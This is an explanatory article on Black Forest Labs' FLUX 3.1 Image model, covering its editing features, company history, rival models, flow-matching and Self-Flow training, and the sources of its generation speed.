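# FLUX 3.1 Image: Black Forest Labs' image model of December 2026

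## What was released and what came before it

FLUX 3.1 Image is an AI model that generates images from written descriptions and edits existing images by following written instructions. Black Forest Labs (BFL), a company with offices in Freiburg, Germany, and San Francisco, released it on 3 December 2026, nine weeks after its predecessor, FLUX 3 Image. It is the newest in a line of image models that BFL began in August 2024, and it competes with models from Google, OpenAI and other firms.

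Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) opens by calling the model "the fastest frontier image model in the world". "Frontier" is industry shorthand for the strongest current models, with no agreed threshold. A small model can usually generate images faster than a large one if users accept lower quality, and BFL had launched a set of small models in January 2026 as "our fastest model family". The new claim therefore requires FLUX 3.1 Image to be among the best models in quality as well as fast. As evidence of quality, BFL cites third-party rankings that place it above Google's Nano Banana 2.1, though several other models rank higher.

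### What FLUX 3.1 Image does

In text-to-image generation, the user types a description of the picture they want, called a prompt, and the model generates a new picture to match. BFL's samples include a mountain lake under bare rock towers and a metal flask on a gray surface.

In image editing, the user supplies an existing picture and an instruction, such as "Make it a foggy morning" or a request to translate a shop sign into English in the same lettering. The hard part is often keeping the rest of the picture unchanged. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) describes the usual failure, in which someone asks for a different jacket and the face or the background changes too. Much of what BFL advertises in FLUX 3.1 Image concerns this problem. A user can brush over part of a photograph to make a mask, which marks the pixels that may change, or draw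 a bounding box, a rectangle that shows where an object or an edit should go. The user can also specify an exact shade by putting a color code in the prompt.

The user can also supply reference images, which show a person, object or style that should reappear in the output. In one of BFL's examples, one picture shows a room and the other a floor lamp, and the user asks the model to put the lamp in the room between the bench and the desk. In another, the model redraws the first picture in the style of the second.

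BFL gives image sizes in megapixels (MP), or millions of pixels, and labels its main sizes 1K, 2K and 4K, which stand for about 1, 4 and 16 MP. The number in each label is roughly how many thousand pixels a square image has on each side, so doubling it quadruples the total. A 4K sample in the announcement measures 4,736 by 3,552 pixels, or 16.8 MP. A 4K frame from BFL's video model has about half as many pixels, at 3,840 by 2,176.

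Developers can choose between a fast mode and a quality mode, which have the same features. BFL recommends fast mode for generating and editing in bulk, and quality mode when lettering, fine detail or consistency across several reference images matters more. BFL did not explain in the announcement how the modes differ internally. It had offered a similar choice in June 2026, when it added a fast mode to its outpainting tool, which extends a picture beyond its borders.

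The two main ways to use the model are Image Studio, BFL's web tool for working on pictures by hand, and the BFL API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model. A retailer's system, for example, can use the API to submit thousands of product photographs with instructions and collect the results automatically. In *FLUX 3.1 Builds a 1-Megapixel Image in About 3 Seconds*, Faisal (2026) also found the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where BFL runs it itself.

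With all of these routes, the model stays on servers that BFL controls. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and train it further. BFL has released open weights, which anyone can download, for several earlier models but not for FLUX 3.1 Image. It does offer to license FLUX weights to companies that want to adapt a model to their own products or visual style.

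### The company

BFL's founders worked on the research that made AI image generation widely available. Robin Rombach, the chief executive, co-authored the paper that introduced latent diffusion, in which a network builds an image in compressed form and a decoder then expands it into pixels. That work led to Stable Diffusion, the 2022 model whose weights anyone could download. *Out of the Black Forest*, an article on the company's debut, describes BFL as "home to alumni of Stability AI", the firm that released Stable Diffusion.

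The company launched publicly in August 2024 with its first model, FLUX.1, and $31 million in seed funding led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many people first saw its work through Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which used FLUX to make a wave of surreal and sometimes controversial pictures. By October 2026, according to Move the Needle, BFL had a team of 100 and had raised more than $450 million. Of that, $300 million came from a round announced in December 2025 that valued the company at $3.25 billion. Salesforce Ventures and AMP, the investor Anjney Midha's firm, co-led the round.

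BFL reaches many of its users through other companies' software. It says that platforms including Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on its models. In June 2026 it reported that FLUX had produced more than 51 million images on Envato, a marketplace for creative material, or roughly a quarter of all images generated there.

BFL has also entered the fashion market. On 2 December 2026, the day before the FLUX 3.1 release, BFL and Graswald AI announced TEXTUR 1, a product that makes pictures of garments on computer-generated models. It runs on a version of FLUX 3 Image that BFL's engineers customized to reproduce each garment's logos, graphics and fabric accurately. The announcement, which appears in Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026), includes endorsements from G-STAR, Lyle & Scott and PUMA. A picture with a distorted logo or an altered weave misrepresents the garment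 and needs retouching, which helps explain why BFL emphasizes fidelity to reference images so heavily in a model it otherwise markets for its speed.

### From FLUX.1 to FLUX 3.1

The table lists the main releases. The dates for January to October 2026 come from Black Forest Labs' *Release Notes* (2026).

| Date | Model | What it added |
| - | - | - |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 | BFL's first model: pictures from text |
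| Mid-2025 | FLUX.1 Kontext | Editing of existing pictures by text instruction |
| November 2025 | FLUX.2 | Several reference images in one request |
| 15 January 2026 | FLUX.2 [klein] | Small, fast versions for consumer hardware |
| 23 July 2026 | FLUX 3 | One base model for images, video and audio |
| 4 August 2026 | FLUX 3 Video | Clips of up to 20 seconds with sound |
| 1 October 2026 | FLUX 3 Image | Bounding boxes for layout and local edits; 4K output |
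| 15 October 2026 | FLUX 3 Image Klein | A smaller FLUX 3 Image with open weights |
| 3 December 2026 | FLUX 3.1 Image | Mask-based editing; a choice of fast or quality mode |

FLUX.1 was a family of models from the start, and its versions differed in openness as well as size. According to Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, anyone could use the smallest and fastest version, [schnell] (German for "fast"), under a permissive license. The middle version, [dev], had open weights for non-commercial use only, and BFL kept the weights of the [pro] models to itself. Willison thought this could be a workable business model, and BFL has continued to open the weights of some models and keep others closed. He was writing about the October 2024 release of FLUX1.1 [pro], which BFL was already promoting as both faster and better than the model before it.

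FLUX.1 Kontext added editing to BFL's main series of models. BFL's documentation describes it as combining text-to-image generation with editing of a supplied picture. FLUX.2 extended this to as many as ten reference images and to output of up to 4 MP. Cloudflare's *Partnering with Black Forest Labs to bring FLUX.2 [dev] to Workers AI* (2025) records that the open-weight version became available on Cloudflare's cloud service on 25 November 2025. FLUX.2 [max], released in December 2025, could search the web for facts to put in a picture, such as the current weather in a city. FLUX.2 [klein] (German for "small") followed in January 2026 in two sizes, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. BFL also sped up two models already on sale, FLUX.2 [flex] in January and FLUX.2 [pro] in March, and reported no loss of quality in either.

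BFL trained FLUX 3 as one network jointly on images, video and audio, instead of on images alone. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) argues that each medium records only part of the same reality. A still image shows where things are at one moment, video shows how they move, and sound gives evidence of what struck what. A model that has to fit all three together should therefore learn more about the world than a model trained on any one. BFL reported that FLUX 3, while still in training, already handled complex prompts and lettering much better than earlier FLUX models did. But BFL also greatly increased the computing power and data behind FLUX 3, which could account for the improvement, so this result is weaker support for the argument than it may appear.

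The company then released the new model's abilities one at a time. *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) announced the general availability of video in August. FLUX 3 Action, a model for controlling robots, followed in September, and FLUX 3 Image in October. FLUX 3 Image used a single API endpoint for generation and editing, and the prompt alone determined which one it did. On 22 October, BFL updated the model to follow instructions more closely when editing with one reference image. Customers didn't have to change anything to get the update, so by December they were already using a version that was better at editing than the one BFL had launched.

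FLUX 3 Image Klein is a separate, smaller model with 5.6 billion parameters. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), it shares the full model's core capabilities, including 4K output and bounding boxes, and runs on a good home computer. The similar names have caused some confusion. Faisal dates FLUX 3 Image to 15 October, about seven weeks before FLUX 3.1 Image, but Klein came out on that date and the full model came out on 1 October.

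Earlier BFL products also accepted masks. FLUX.1 Fill, an older model, filled in a masked region from a text prompt, and FLUX Erase, a tool from May 2026, removed whatever a mask covered. Both were specialized products, whereas FLUX 3.1 Image is a general model that accepts masks and also handles generation, reference images and bounding boxes.

BFL has disclosed much less about how it built the new model. The announcement gives no parameter count and does not describe the network or its training, beyond saying that BFL trained the model to stay faithful to references and make precise edits. The name and shared features suggest, but do not establish, that FLUX 3.1 Image derives from the FLUX 3 base model.

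### The rival models

Google's Nano Banana 2.1 is the only competitor BFL names in the text of the announcement. Google released the first Nano Banana, the image model of its Gemini family, in August 2025. Like FLUX 3.1 Image, it generates and edits images.

OpenAI's counterpart is GPT Image, the line of models that generates images in ChatGPT. OpenAI made the first one available to developers in April 2025, and the line has since reached version 2.5. Seedream 5.5 comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. On 2 December 2026, BFL and Graswald AI published a comparison of TEXTUR 1 with Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.5, GPT Image and other models. TEXTUR 1 is a customized version of FLUX 3 Image, so the results do not show how FLUX 3.1 Image would perform.

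BFL's October 2026 comparison for FLUX 3 Image Klein included smaller or more open models. Qwen-Image 2.1, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has open weights and 7 billion parameters. Ideogram V4.5 is a closed model from the Canadian company Ideogram, which became known for legible lettering inside pictures. Krea 2, from the American company Krea, is the largest of the open models in that comparison at 12.9 billion parameters, and it generates pictures but does not edit them. Krea has since added an editing model, Krea 3, which it describes as a "frontier image-to-image model for fast, cost-efficient editing". BFL promotes FLUX 3.1 Image in almost the same way.

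## How a FLUX model makes an image from noise

A FLUX model starts with random noise and turns it into an image over several passes through a neural network. BFL's announcement doesn't describe the network inside FLUX 3.1 Image, so the nearest evidence comes from the open-weight FLUX 3 Image Klein. NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) lists that model's three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, a transformer that refines the noise, and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and the compressed form the transformer works in. FLUX.2 has the same three parts, so FLUX 3.1 Image very probably has them too, although their sizes and details may differ.

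### From prompt to pixels

Suppose a user asks for a square picture of a mountain lake, 1,024 pixels on each side. The text encoder runs first. In Klein, this is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba with about 4 billion parameters. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each. These numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different values beside "river" than beside "loan". The pipeline takes the numbers from inside the language model and passes them on without generating a text reply.

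According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Flux2*, the FLUX.2 pipeline uses a language model from the French company Mistral to encode the prompt. It collects numbers from three of that model's layers and accepts up to 512 prompt tokens by default. It can also expand a short prompt into a more detailed one before encoding it. BFL offers the same feature for Klein as "prompt upsampling".

Next, the program draws random numbers to serve as the noise. It draws them in latent space, the compressed form that the autoencoder produces, so it needs far fewer than it would for a grid of a million noisy pixels. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that rebuilds it with little visible loss. The best public figures for the compression come from *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026),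 a BFL paper that used the FLUX.2 autoencoder in some of its experiments. With that autoencoder, one token stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the lake picture becomes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 tokens. Each token holds 128 numbers in place of the 768 color values in its square (256 pixels times three colors), a sixfold compression.

At the same rate, the 4,736-by-3,552 sample in BFL's FLUX 3.1 announcement would take 65,712 tokens, 16 times as many as the lake picture. FLUX 3.1 Image may compress differently, but some compression of this kind makes large pictures practical to compute, because a transformer compares every token with every other.

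The prompt affects the picture through that comparison, which is known as attention. The transformer updates each token using information from all the others, weighted by relevance. According to NVIDIA, Klein first processes the text and the noisy image in separate streams, then combines them with joint attention. A patch near the top of the lake picture can draw on the words "rock towers" and on the patches below it, where a reflection has to match.

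The transformer works on an image in multiple passes, called sampling steps. In each step, it outputs a direction in which each image token's numbers should change. A short program called the sampler moves the whole latent image some distance in those directions, and the transformer runs again on the result. After the last step, the decoder expands the latent image into pixels.

The pipeline gives the same picture if the model, settings, prompt and starting noise are all the same. Developers can fix the noise by supplying a seed number. Hugging Face suggests keeping the same noise and changing the prompt as a way to adjust a picture without starting from an unrelated one.

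Many pipelines use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect of the prompt. At each step the network runs once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predicted directions. Stronger guidance makes the image match the prompt more closely but usually reduces its quality somewhat. The base version of FLUX.2 [klein] has a guidance setting, but the step-distilled version, which has had extra training to reduce the number of steps, ignores it.

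### How reference images enter

The encoder half of the autoencoder compresses each reference image into latent form, and the pipeline adds the resulting tokens to the transformer's input. NVIDIA describes reference images as an optional third stream in Klein, alongside the text and the noisy target image.

Unlike the target's tokens, reference tokens hold a finished picture from the start. The sampler changes only the target's tokens, while attention lets those tokens draw on the references at every step. In BFL's example of a floor lamp and a room, one group of tokens holds the lamp's shape and color, another holds the bench and desk, and the text tokens hold the instruction about where to put the lamp. The transformer generates a new lamp based on the old one rather than copying it pixel by pixel, which is why a logo or a face can come out slightly wrong.

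Editing works in much the same way, with the picture to be edited as one of the references. Klein accepts up to ten reference images. At the compression rate above, each 1 MP reference would add another 4,096 tokens, so a request with one reference would have twice as many image tokens as one without.

### Flow matching

A FLUX model's transformer learns through flow matching which direction leads from noise toward an image. Chefer and colleagues use a version of flow matching that can be written in a few lines of mathematics.

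Let x₀ be a real picture from the training set, in latent form, and let x₁ be random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two in a proportion set by a number t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, at t = 1 it is pure noise, and at t = 0.5 it is half of each. As t rises, the mixture moves along a straight line from picture to noise. Its rate of change, or velocity, is the same everywhere on that line:

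v = x₁ − x₀

The network, written f, receives the mixture xₜ and the value of t. (It receives the encoded prompt as well, which the formulas leave out.) Its task is to predict the velocity. The training loss is the squared error, averaged over many pictures, noise samples and values of t:

L = E ‖f(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

During training the right answer is always available, because the program made the mixture itself and knows both ingredients. During generation there is only noise. The sampler sets t = 1 and solves the equation dx/dt = f(x, t) backwards until t reaches 0. The simplest way to do so is Euler's method, which FLUX.2's standard pipeline uses. It asks the network for the velocity, moves a short distance Δ in a straight line, and repeats:

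new x = x − Δ·f(x, t)

Suppose the training set contains only one picture, made of a single number, 3, and the noise happens to be −1. The velocity is −1 − 3 = −4. One full step gives −1 − 1·(−4) = 3, which matches the picture. Two half steps pass through 1 and also end at 3. Because the path is straight, extra steps don't make the result more accurate.

Now suppose the training set contains two pictures, −1 and +1, in equal numbers, and the noise is 0.5. At t = 1 the input is pure noise, so it doesn't indicate which picture should come out. The velocity would be 1.5 for the picture −1 and −0.5 for the picture +1. A network that minimizes squared error predicts the average of the possible velocities, which is 0.5 here. One full step therefore lands on 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, halfway between the two pictures.

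Shorter steps allow the network to adjust the direction more often. If the noise follows a standard bell curve, the ideal prediction for this example is exactly f(x, t) = (x − m)/t, where m = tanh(x(1 − t)/t²) is the average of the two pictures, weighted by how likely each is given the current x. The table shows the sampler's progress from the same starting noise with equal steps. The correct result is +1.

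| Steps | Values along the way | Distance from +1 at the end |
| - | - | - |
| 1 | 0.5 → 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.5 → 0.33 → 0.29 → 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.5 → 0.38 → 0.31 → 0.42 → 1.00 | under 0.001 |

The network in this example is perfect, so all of the error comes from the length of the steps. Each training line is straight, but many lines cross at each point, and the network can only learn their average direction there. That average changes along the path. The path from 0.5 first falls toward the middle, then bends upward once the input makes +1 more likely. A long step continues in its starting direction and misses the bend.

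The average of all the pictures that fit a prompt is a blur, and using too few steps leaves some of that blur in the result. Hugging Face's default for FLUX.2 is 50 steps. Step distillation trains a network to take longer steps accurately, so it needs fewer of them.

Samplers also space their steps unevenly. Chefer and colleagues replace each evenly spaced t with αt/(1 + (α − 1)t), and choose α to suit the autoencoder. For the FLUX.2 autoencoder they use α = 6.93, which moves the halfway point of the schedule from t = 0.5 to about 0.87. Half of the steps then fall in the noisiest eighth of the path, where the broad layout of the picture is not yet fixed.

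### Self-Flow, the training method behind FLUX 3

Plain flow matching does little to make a network learn what the objects in a picture are, because the network can remove much of the noise using neighboring patches. A patch of sky, for example, usually continues the sky next to it. Faces, hands and lettering have the most errors, because a patch of a hand can match the patches around it even when the hand has six fingers.

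Before 2026, the usual remedy was to train the image generator with help from another network. In a method called REPA (representation alignment), the generator is also trained to make its internal features resemble those of DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained to group images by content. Chefer and colleagues agree that this helps, but they dropped external encoders such as DINOv2 for three reasons.

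Image quality fell when the researchers replaced the small version of DINOv2 with larger and newer relatives, and the most capable encoder they tried did worst. They take this to mean that a fixed outside network becomes a bottleneck for the generator. Using an encoder also didn't reliably help with other media. On video, two encoders designed for tasks such as video understanding and depth estimation gave worse results than no encoder. It was also hard to predict which encoder would suit a task. SigLIP 2 did slightly worse than DINOv2 at text-to-image generation, even though its training included text, which should have made it a natural fit.

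The evidence that external alignment made audio generation worse is weaker than the paper makes it sound. In its results, alignment with the audio encoder MERT did almost as well as plain flow matching on one measure and slightly better on the other two.

Their replacement, Self-Flow, gets the extra training signal from the generator itself. It works as follows:

1. The program draws two noise levels for one training picture, for example t = 0.8 and s = 0.3.
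2. It picks a random quarter of the picture's tokens and gives them one level. All the other tokens get the other level, so one input contains both heavily and lightly damaged patches. (For video the share is a tenth, and for audio it is half.)
3. The network in training, called the student, receives this mixed input and predicts the velocity for every token, as in ordinary flow matching.
4. A second copy of the network, called the teacher, receives the same picture with every token at the lower of the two noise levels.
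5. The student also has to predict the teacher's internal features from its own, more damaged input.

The teacher does no training of its own. After each update it keeps 99.99% of its old weights and takes 0.01% from the student, so it is a slowly moving average of what the student has learned. The student makes its prediction from a layer about 30% of the way through the network, and the target comes from a layer about 70% of the way through the teacher, where features tend to describe content more than texture. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. The complete loss is

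L = (flow-matching loss) + 0.8 × (feature loss)

and the feature loss falls as the agreement rises. To do well, the student must use the cleaner patches to work out what the noisier ones contain, even when they are far apart in the picture.

Chefer and colleagues also tried two simpler schemes, one that replaced some tokens with pure noise and one that gave every token its own random noise level. Both made the generated images considerably worse. Their explanation is that all tokens share one noise level during generation, and networks trained with these schemes had rarely seen inputs like that. Using two noise levels is a compromise that keeps training closer to generation.

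They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the feature loss, the error score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, rose by more than four points. It rose by more than one point when they kept the feature loss but used only a single noise level.

### How well Self-Flow worked

The main measure in these experiments is FID (Fréchet inception distance), the distance between the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real images and from generated ones. Lower scores are better. The video and audio scores in the table apply the same idea with other networks. The column for external encoders shows results for REPA with DINOv2, except for audio, where the encoder is MERT. SRA is the best earlier method that needs no external encoder.

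| Task | Plain flow matching | External encoder | SRA | Self-Flow |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| ImageNet images (FID) | 8.3 | 5.89 | 7.27 | 5.70 |
| Text-to-image (FID) | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.70 | 3.61 |
| Text-to-video (FVD) | 50.95 | 49.59 | 49.75 | 47.81 |
| Text-to-audio (Fréchet audio distance) | 148.87 | 148.88 | 147.22 | 145.65 |

The ImageNet models had about 675 million parameters and generated pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. They trained for 4 million steps, except the plain version, which trained for 7 million. For the other tasks, Chefer and colleagues used the FLUX.2 transformer design with about 625 million parameters. The text-to-image models trained for a million steps on 20 million captioned pictures, and the video models for 600,000 steps on 6 million clips.

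Self-Flow has the best score in every row, but some of the margins are small. On ImageNet it beats REPA by about 3%, and REPA is slightly ahead on two secondary measures. That comparison favors REPA, since the training of DINOv2 relied heavily on ImageNet. In text-to-image generation, SRA has the second-best score, only 0.09 behind. The clearest gain there is in training time, since Self-Flow converges about 2.8 times faster than REPA. Each training step takes more computation because the teacher needs its own pass, but generating an image does not, because the teacher is used only in training.

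The paper's best ImageNet result still used an external encoder. Some researchers build the autoencoder itself from a pretrained image encoder, so that the latent space already describes content. A model with such an autoencoder scored 3.24 after a million steps, and adding Self-Flow improved that to 2.95. Chefer and colleagues object that these autoencoders reconstruct images less faithfully and are hard to adapt to other resolutions and media. Those are good reasons for a company that sells 4K editing to avoid them, but the result suggests that external encoders may still be useful.

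For FLUX 3, a much larger model, the scaling experiment is more informative than any single score. The team trained text-to-image models with 290 million, 420 million, 625 million and 1 billion parameters. The gap between Self-Flow and REPA widened at each size, and the Self-Flow model with 625 million parameters beat the REPA model with 1 billion. The trend is encouraging for BFL, but it covers little more than a threefold range of sizes, and even Klein is more than five times larger than the largest model tested.

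### Training on images, video and audio together

In flow matching, x₀ can be any sequence of tokens, not just one that represents a picture, and a separate autoencoder for each medium can produce those tokens. In the Self-Flow experiments, the video autoencoder produced about one latent frame for every four video frames, so 45 small frames became roughly 3,000 tokens. The audio autoencoder produced 25 tokens per second of sound. One transformer could then train on images, video and audio with the same loss.

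Chefer and colleagues trained single models in this way and varied the weight of each medium in the loss. Self-Flow improved on plain flow matching for images, video and audio at once, even when the weights strongly favored one of them. They also trained a multimodal model with 4 billion parameters, the largest in the main experiments, and found that it rendered lettering much more accurately with Self-Flow than without. The paper shows sample pictures for this model, which are weaker evidence than a score over thousands of images.

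In another test, one of the joint models was trained further to predict robot movements along with video, using 73,500 recorded episodes. Early in that training, the version with plain flow matching failed every task that involved opening something and placing an object, while the Self-Flow version had some success. Later the two versions did equally well on single-object tasks, but Self-Flow kept a clear lead on tasks with several objects or stages. This fits the claim that Self-Flow learns more about how the parts of a scene relate.

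Black Forest Labs says that FLUX 3 builds on Self-Flow and that all of FLUX 3's abilities come from one underlying flow-matching model. Klein inherits what FLUX 3 learned from the three media.

The multimodal experiments with Self-Flow do not settle BFL's argument that a model learns more from images, video and sound together than from any one of them. They show that Self-Flow trains a joint model better than the method it was compared with, but they don't test whether a joint model makes better still images than one trained on images alone with the same computing power. Sound seems the least likely of the three to help with a product photograph. Video is more plausible, since it shows the same object from several angles and in changing light, which is close to what a model needs when it puts a reference object into a new scene.

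### What BFL has disclosed about FLUX 3.1 Image

The table sets the announcement of FLUX 3.1 Image beside the public details of Klein.

| | FLUX 3.1 Image | FLUX 3 Image Klein |
| - | - | - |
| Size of the image generator | Not in the announcement | 5.6 billion parameters |
| Text encoder | Not in the announcement | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct |
| Sampling steps | Not in the announcement | 50 for the base model and 16 for the distilled one, in published timings |
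| Reference images | Several; no limit in the announcement | Up to 10 |
| Training data | Not in the announcement | Builds on FLUX 3's joint training on images, video and audio |

According to Black Forest Labs, Klein's 5.6 billion parameters are those of the image generator alone. A computer running Klein must also handle the text encoder, which brings the total to nearly 10 billion.

FLUX 3.1 Image probably shares some of Klein's design. BFL has used the combination of text encoder, transformer and autoencoder across generations, and the whole FLUX 3 family is based on flow matching, so a change to either within nine weeks of FLUX 3 Image would be surprising. Klein's parameter count is a poor guide to the new model's size, because Klein is the small member of the family and BFL sells FLUX 3.1 Image as its best model. Klein's step count is also a poor guide, because BFL could have reached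 the new model's speed with fewer steps, a smaller network, faster hardware or some mixture of these.

Training data is the largest gap. The Self-Flow paper describes BFL's research collections, which include 200 million images with four captions each, but BFL used those for experiments, and they may have little in common with a commercial model's training data. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* reports that FLUX 3 used tens of millions of hours of video, plus hundreds of thousands of hours showing people or machines handling objects. These figures come from a third party's summary, so they are less reliable than a statement from BFL would be, and they describe the base model of July. The announcement of FLUX 3.1 Image does not say what data BFL added for the new version or where the pictures came from.

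## How fast it is, and what determines the time

FLUX 3.1 Image takes about three seconds to generate a 1 MP picture and at least four to edit one. The table gives the times Black Forest Labs published with the model.

| Task and mode | 1 MP | 16 MP | Increase |
| - | - | - | - |
| Generation, fast | 2.7 s | 13.0 s | 4.8-fold |
| Generation, quality | 3.2 s | 13.0–20.5 s | – |
| Editing, fast | 4.0 s | 13.0–20.5 s | – |
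| Editing, quality | 4.5 s | 20.5 s | 4.6-fold |

At 16 MP, times range from 13.0 to 20.5 s across both tasks and both modes. The shortest time is almost certainly for generation in fast mode and the longest for editing in quality mode, since those are the fastest and slowest cases at 1 MP.

BFL's headline claims are looser than its figures. BFL advertises that the model can "generate and edit images in 3 seconds", which is fair rounding for generation at 1 MP in either mode, but editing takes a third to a half longer. At 16 MP, the claim of "under 15 seconds" is accurate for generation in fast mode but not for editing in quality mode, which takes about 20 seconds. Generation in quality mode and editing in fast mode fall somewhere in between, and the range alone doesn't show whether they take less than 15 seconds.

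### Where the seconds go

Latency is the time from sending a request to having the finished image, and only part of it goes to making the picture. The request first travels to BFL's servers and waits for a free GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs these models). A language model may then rewrite the prompt into a longer one. After that come the text encoder, the transformer's sampling steps and the decoder, and finally the picture travels back. Written as a sum:

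T = network + queue + prompt rewriting + text encoding + (number of steps × time per step) + decoding

Prompt rewriting can take a large share of the total time. The text encoder processes the whole prompt in one pass, but a language model generates new text one token at a time, so adding a hundred words takes more than a hundred sequential passes.

Published times for the open-weight FLUX 3 Image Klein, both on bare hardware and through BFL's API, show how large the other terms can be. According to Black Forest Labs, NVIDIA measured 0.55 s for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image on a GB300, one of its data-center GPUs. Through the API, the median for an image of about that size was 4.54 s. Both figures are for the step-distilled version of Klein. If BFL's servers had been as fast as NVIDIA's test machine, the GPU work would have taken about an eighth of the customer's wait. The real share is probably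 larger, since the servers may use slower GPUs or less optimized software, but those differences seem unlikely to account for the whole four-second gap.

People who run the model at home don't wait for a queue or the network. It takes about 4 s on an RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, which is slightly less than an API customer waits. It takes 8.9 s on the cheaper RTX 4070. Hardware alone accounts for a 16-fold difference in time between the GB300 and the RTX 4070.

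FLUX 3.1 Image came out seven weeks after Klein and is probably the larger model, but its fast mode beats Klein's API time by 1.8 s. The gap is wider for editing, which takes FLUX 3.1 Image 4.0 s and Klein 7.18 s. Up to four seconds of Klein's API time is spent outside the GPU, so BFL could have saved 1.8 s by shortening the queue or rewriting prompts with a faster language model. The new network may also be very fast, but the 1.8 s saving doesn't require it.

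### Fewer steps

In step distillation, the teacher is a slow network that takes many short steps. The student, usually a copy of the teacher, learns to cover the same distance in one long step.

In the earlier example with two pictures, −1 and +1, the ideal flow-matching network started from a noise value of 0.5 and ended at 0 after one step, or at 1.00 after four. Step distillation records the four-step result and trains the student on the pair (0.5, 1.00). The student learns to predict a velocity of −0.5, so one full step gives 0.5 − 1·(−0.5) = 1.00.

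This works because the teacher always turns the same noise into the same picture, so the student has only one right answer to learn. Ordinary training, by contrast, combines the same noise with both pictures, so the network learns their average.

The same example shows a drawback of distillation. The teacher turns every noise value above 0 into +1 and every value below 0 into −1, so the student has to learn an abrupt jump at 0. Neural networks tend to smooth out such jumps, so the student may turn a noise value very close to 0 into something between −1 and +1. In real models, distillation usually causes some loss of fine detail and less variety between pictures. Developers can reduce these effects by keeping more steps, and BFL's distilled Klein still takes 16.

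The distilled model also saves time by not using classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step. EconoTimes' *FLUX 3 Image Klein Distilled Model Edits a 2,048-by-2,048 Image* (2026) reports NVIDIA's times for both versions at about 4 MP on one B200, another data-center GPU.

| Version | Steps | Guidance | Network passes | Generation | Editing |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Base | 50 | Yes | 100 | 14.70 s | 40.29 s |
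| Distilled | 16 | No | 16 | 2.71 s | 7.48 s |

The distilled model makes about 6 times fewer passes and runs 5.4 times faster, for both generation and editing. Text encoding and decoding take the same time in both versions, which would roughly account for the difference between 6 and 5.4. On the GB300, the base model took 1.7 s and the distilled one 0.55 s. This ratio of 3.1 matches the ratio of steps alone, so NVIDIA probably ran the base model without guidance or ran the two passes in parallel.

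FLUX 3.1 Image is probably step-distilled as well. Even the small Klein takes 1.7 s for 50 steps on the fastest GPU in NVIDIA's tests, so it would be hard for a larger network running as many steps to return an image to a customer within 2.7 s.

### Faster steps

The other way to shorten sampling is to make each pass faster. In November 2026, NVIDIA tried several techniques for this on Klein.

The first is to store numbers less precisely. In the common BF16 format each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 5.6 billion weights of Klein's image generator fill 11.2 GB. An 8-bit format halves that to 5.6 GB. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses 4 bits, which allow at most 16 different values, so small blocks of numbers share a scale factor that fits those values to the right range. The GPU then has less data to fetch from memory and can do more multiplications per second.

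Compilation also saves time by reducing how often the GPU reads and writes memory. One pass through a transformer consists of many small operations, and a GPU that runs them one by one writes each result to memory, then reads it back for the next operation. A compiler analyzes the sequence in advance and merges neighboring operations, so intermediate results can stay on the chip.

Two further techniques speed up attention, the part of the network that compares every token with every other. Quantized attention does the comparisons in 8-bit numbers. Sparse attention skips pairs of tokens that have little effect on each other. NVIDIA skipped no pairs in the first 12 or 16 steps, presumably because the early steps determine the layout of the picture.

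Much of what the network computes hardly changes from one step to the next, so the program can cache some layers' results and reuse them instead of running those layers again.

Finally, several GPUs can share the work on one picture. If the model uses guidance, one group of GPUs can run the pass with the prompt while another runs the pass without it. A method called Ulysses also divides the tokens of a single pass among the GPUs. For the attention layers, the GPUs exchange data so that each has all the tokens but does only some of the comparisons.

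The table shows what NVIDIA gained. All of the figures that specify a size are for pictures of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

| Technique | Speedup | Setup |
| - | - | - |
| NVFP4 numbers, merged operations and compilation | Up to 1.62× for generation, 1.58× for editing | One B200, compared with BF16 |
| Quantized attention | 1.18× | Base model |
| Sparse attention | 1.30× with 12 dense steps, 1.24× with 16 | Base model; sampling and decoding only |
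| Caching | 1.94× | Base model |
| Eight GPUs | 5.0× for base, 2.5× for distilled | Eight B200s instead of one |
| Combined optimizations | 3.46× for generation, 4.45× for editing | Base model on one B200, compared with uncompiled BF16 |

Most of the figures for single techniques come from an AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's article, and a warning on the summary tells readers to verify it. The figures mostly match those in EconoTimes, but for quantized attention on the distilled model the summary lists a speedup of 1.18 and EconoTimes lists 1.16.

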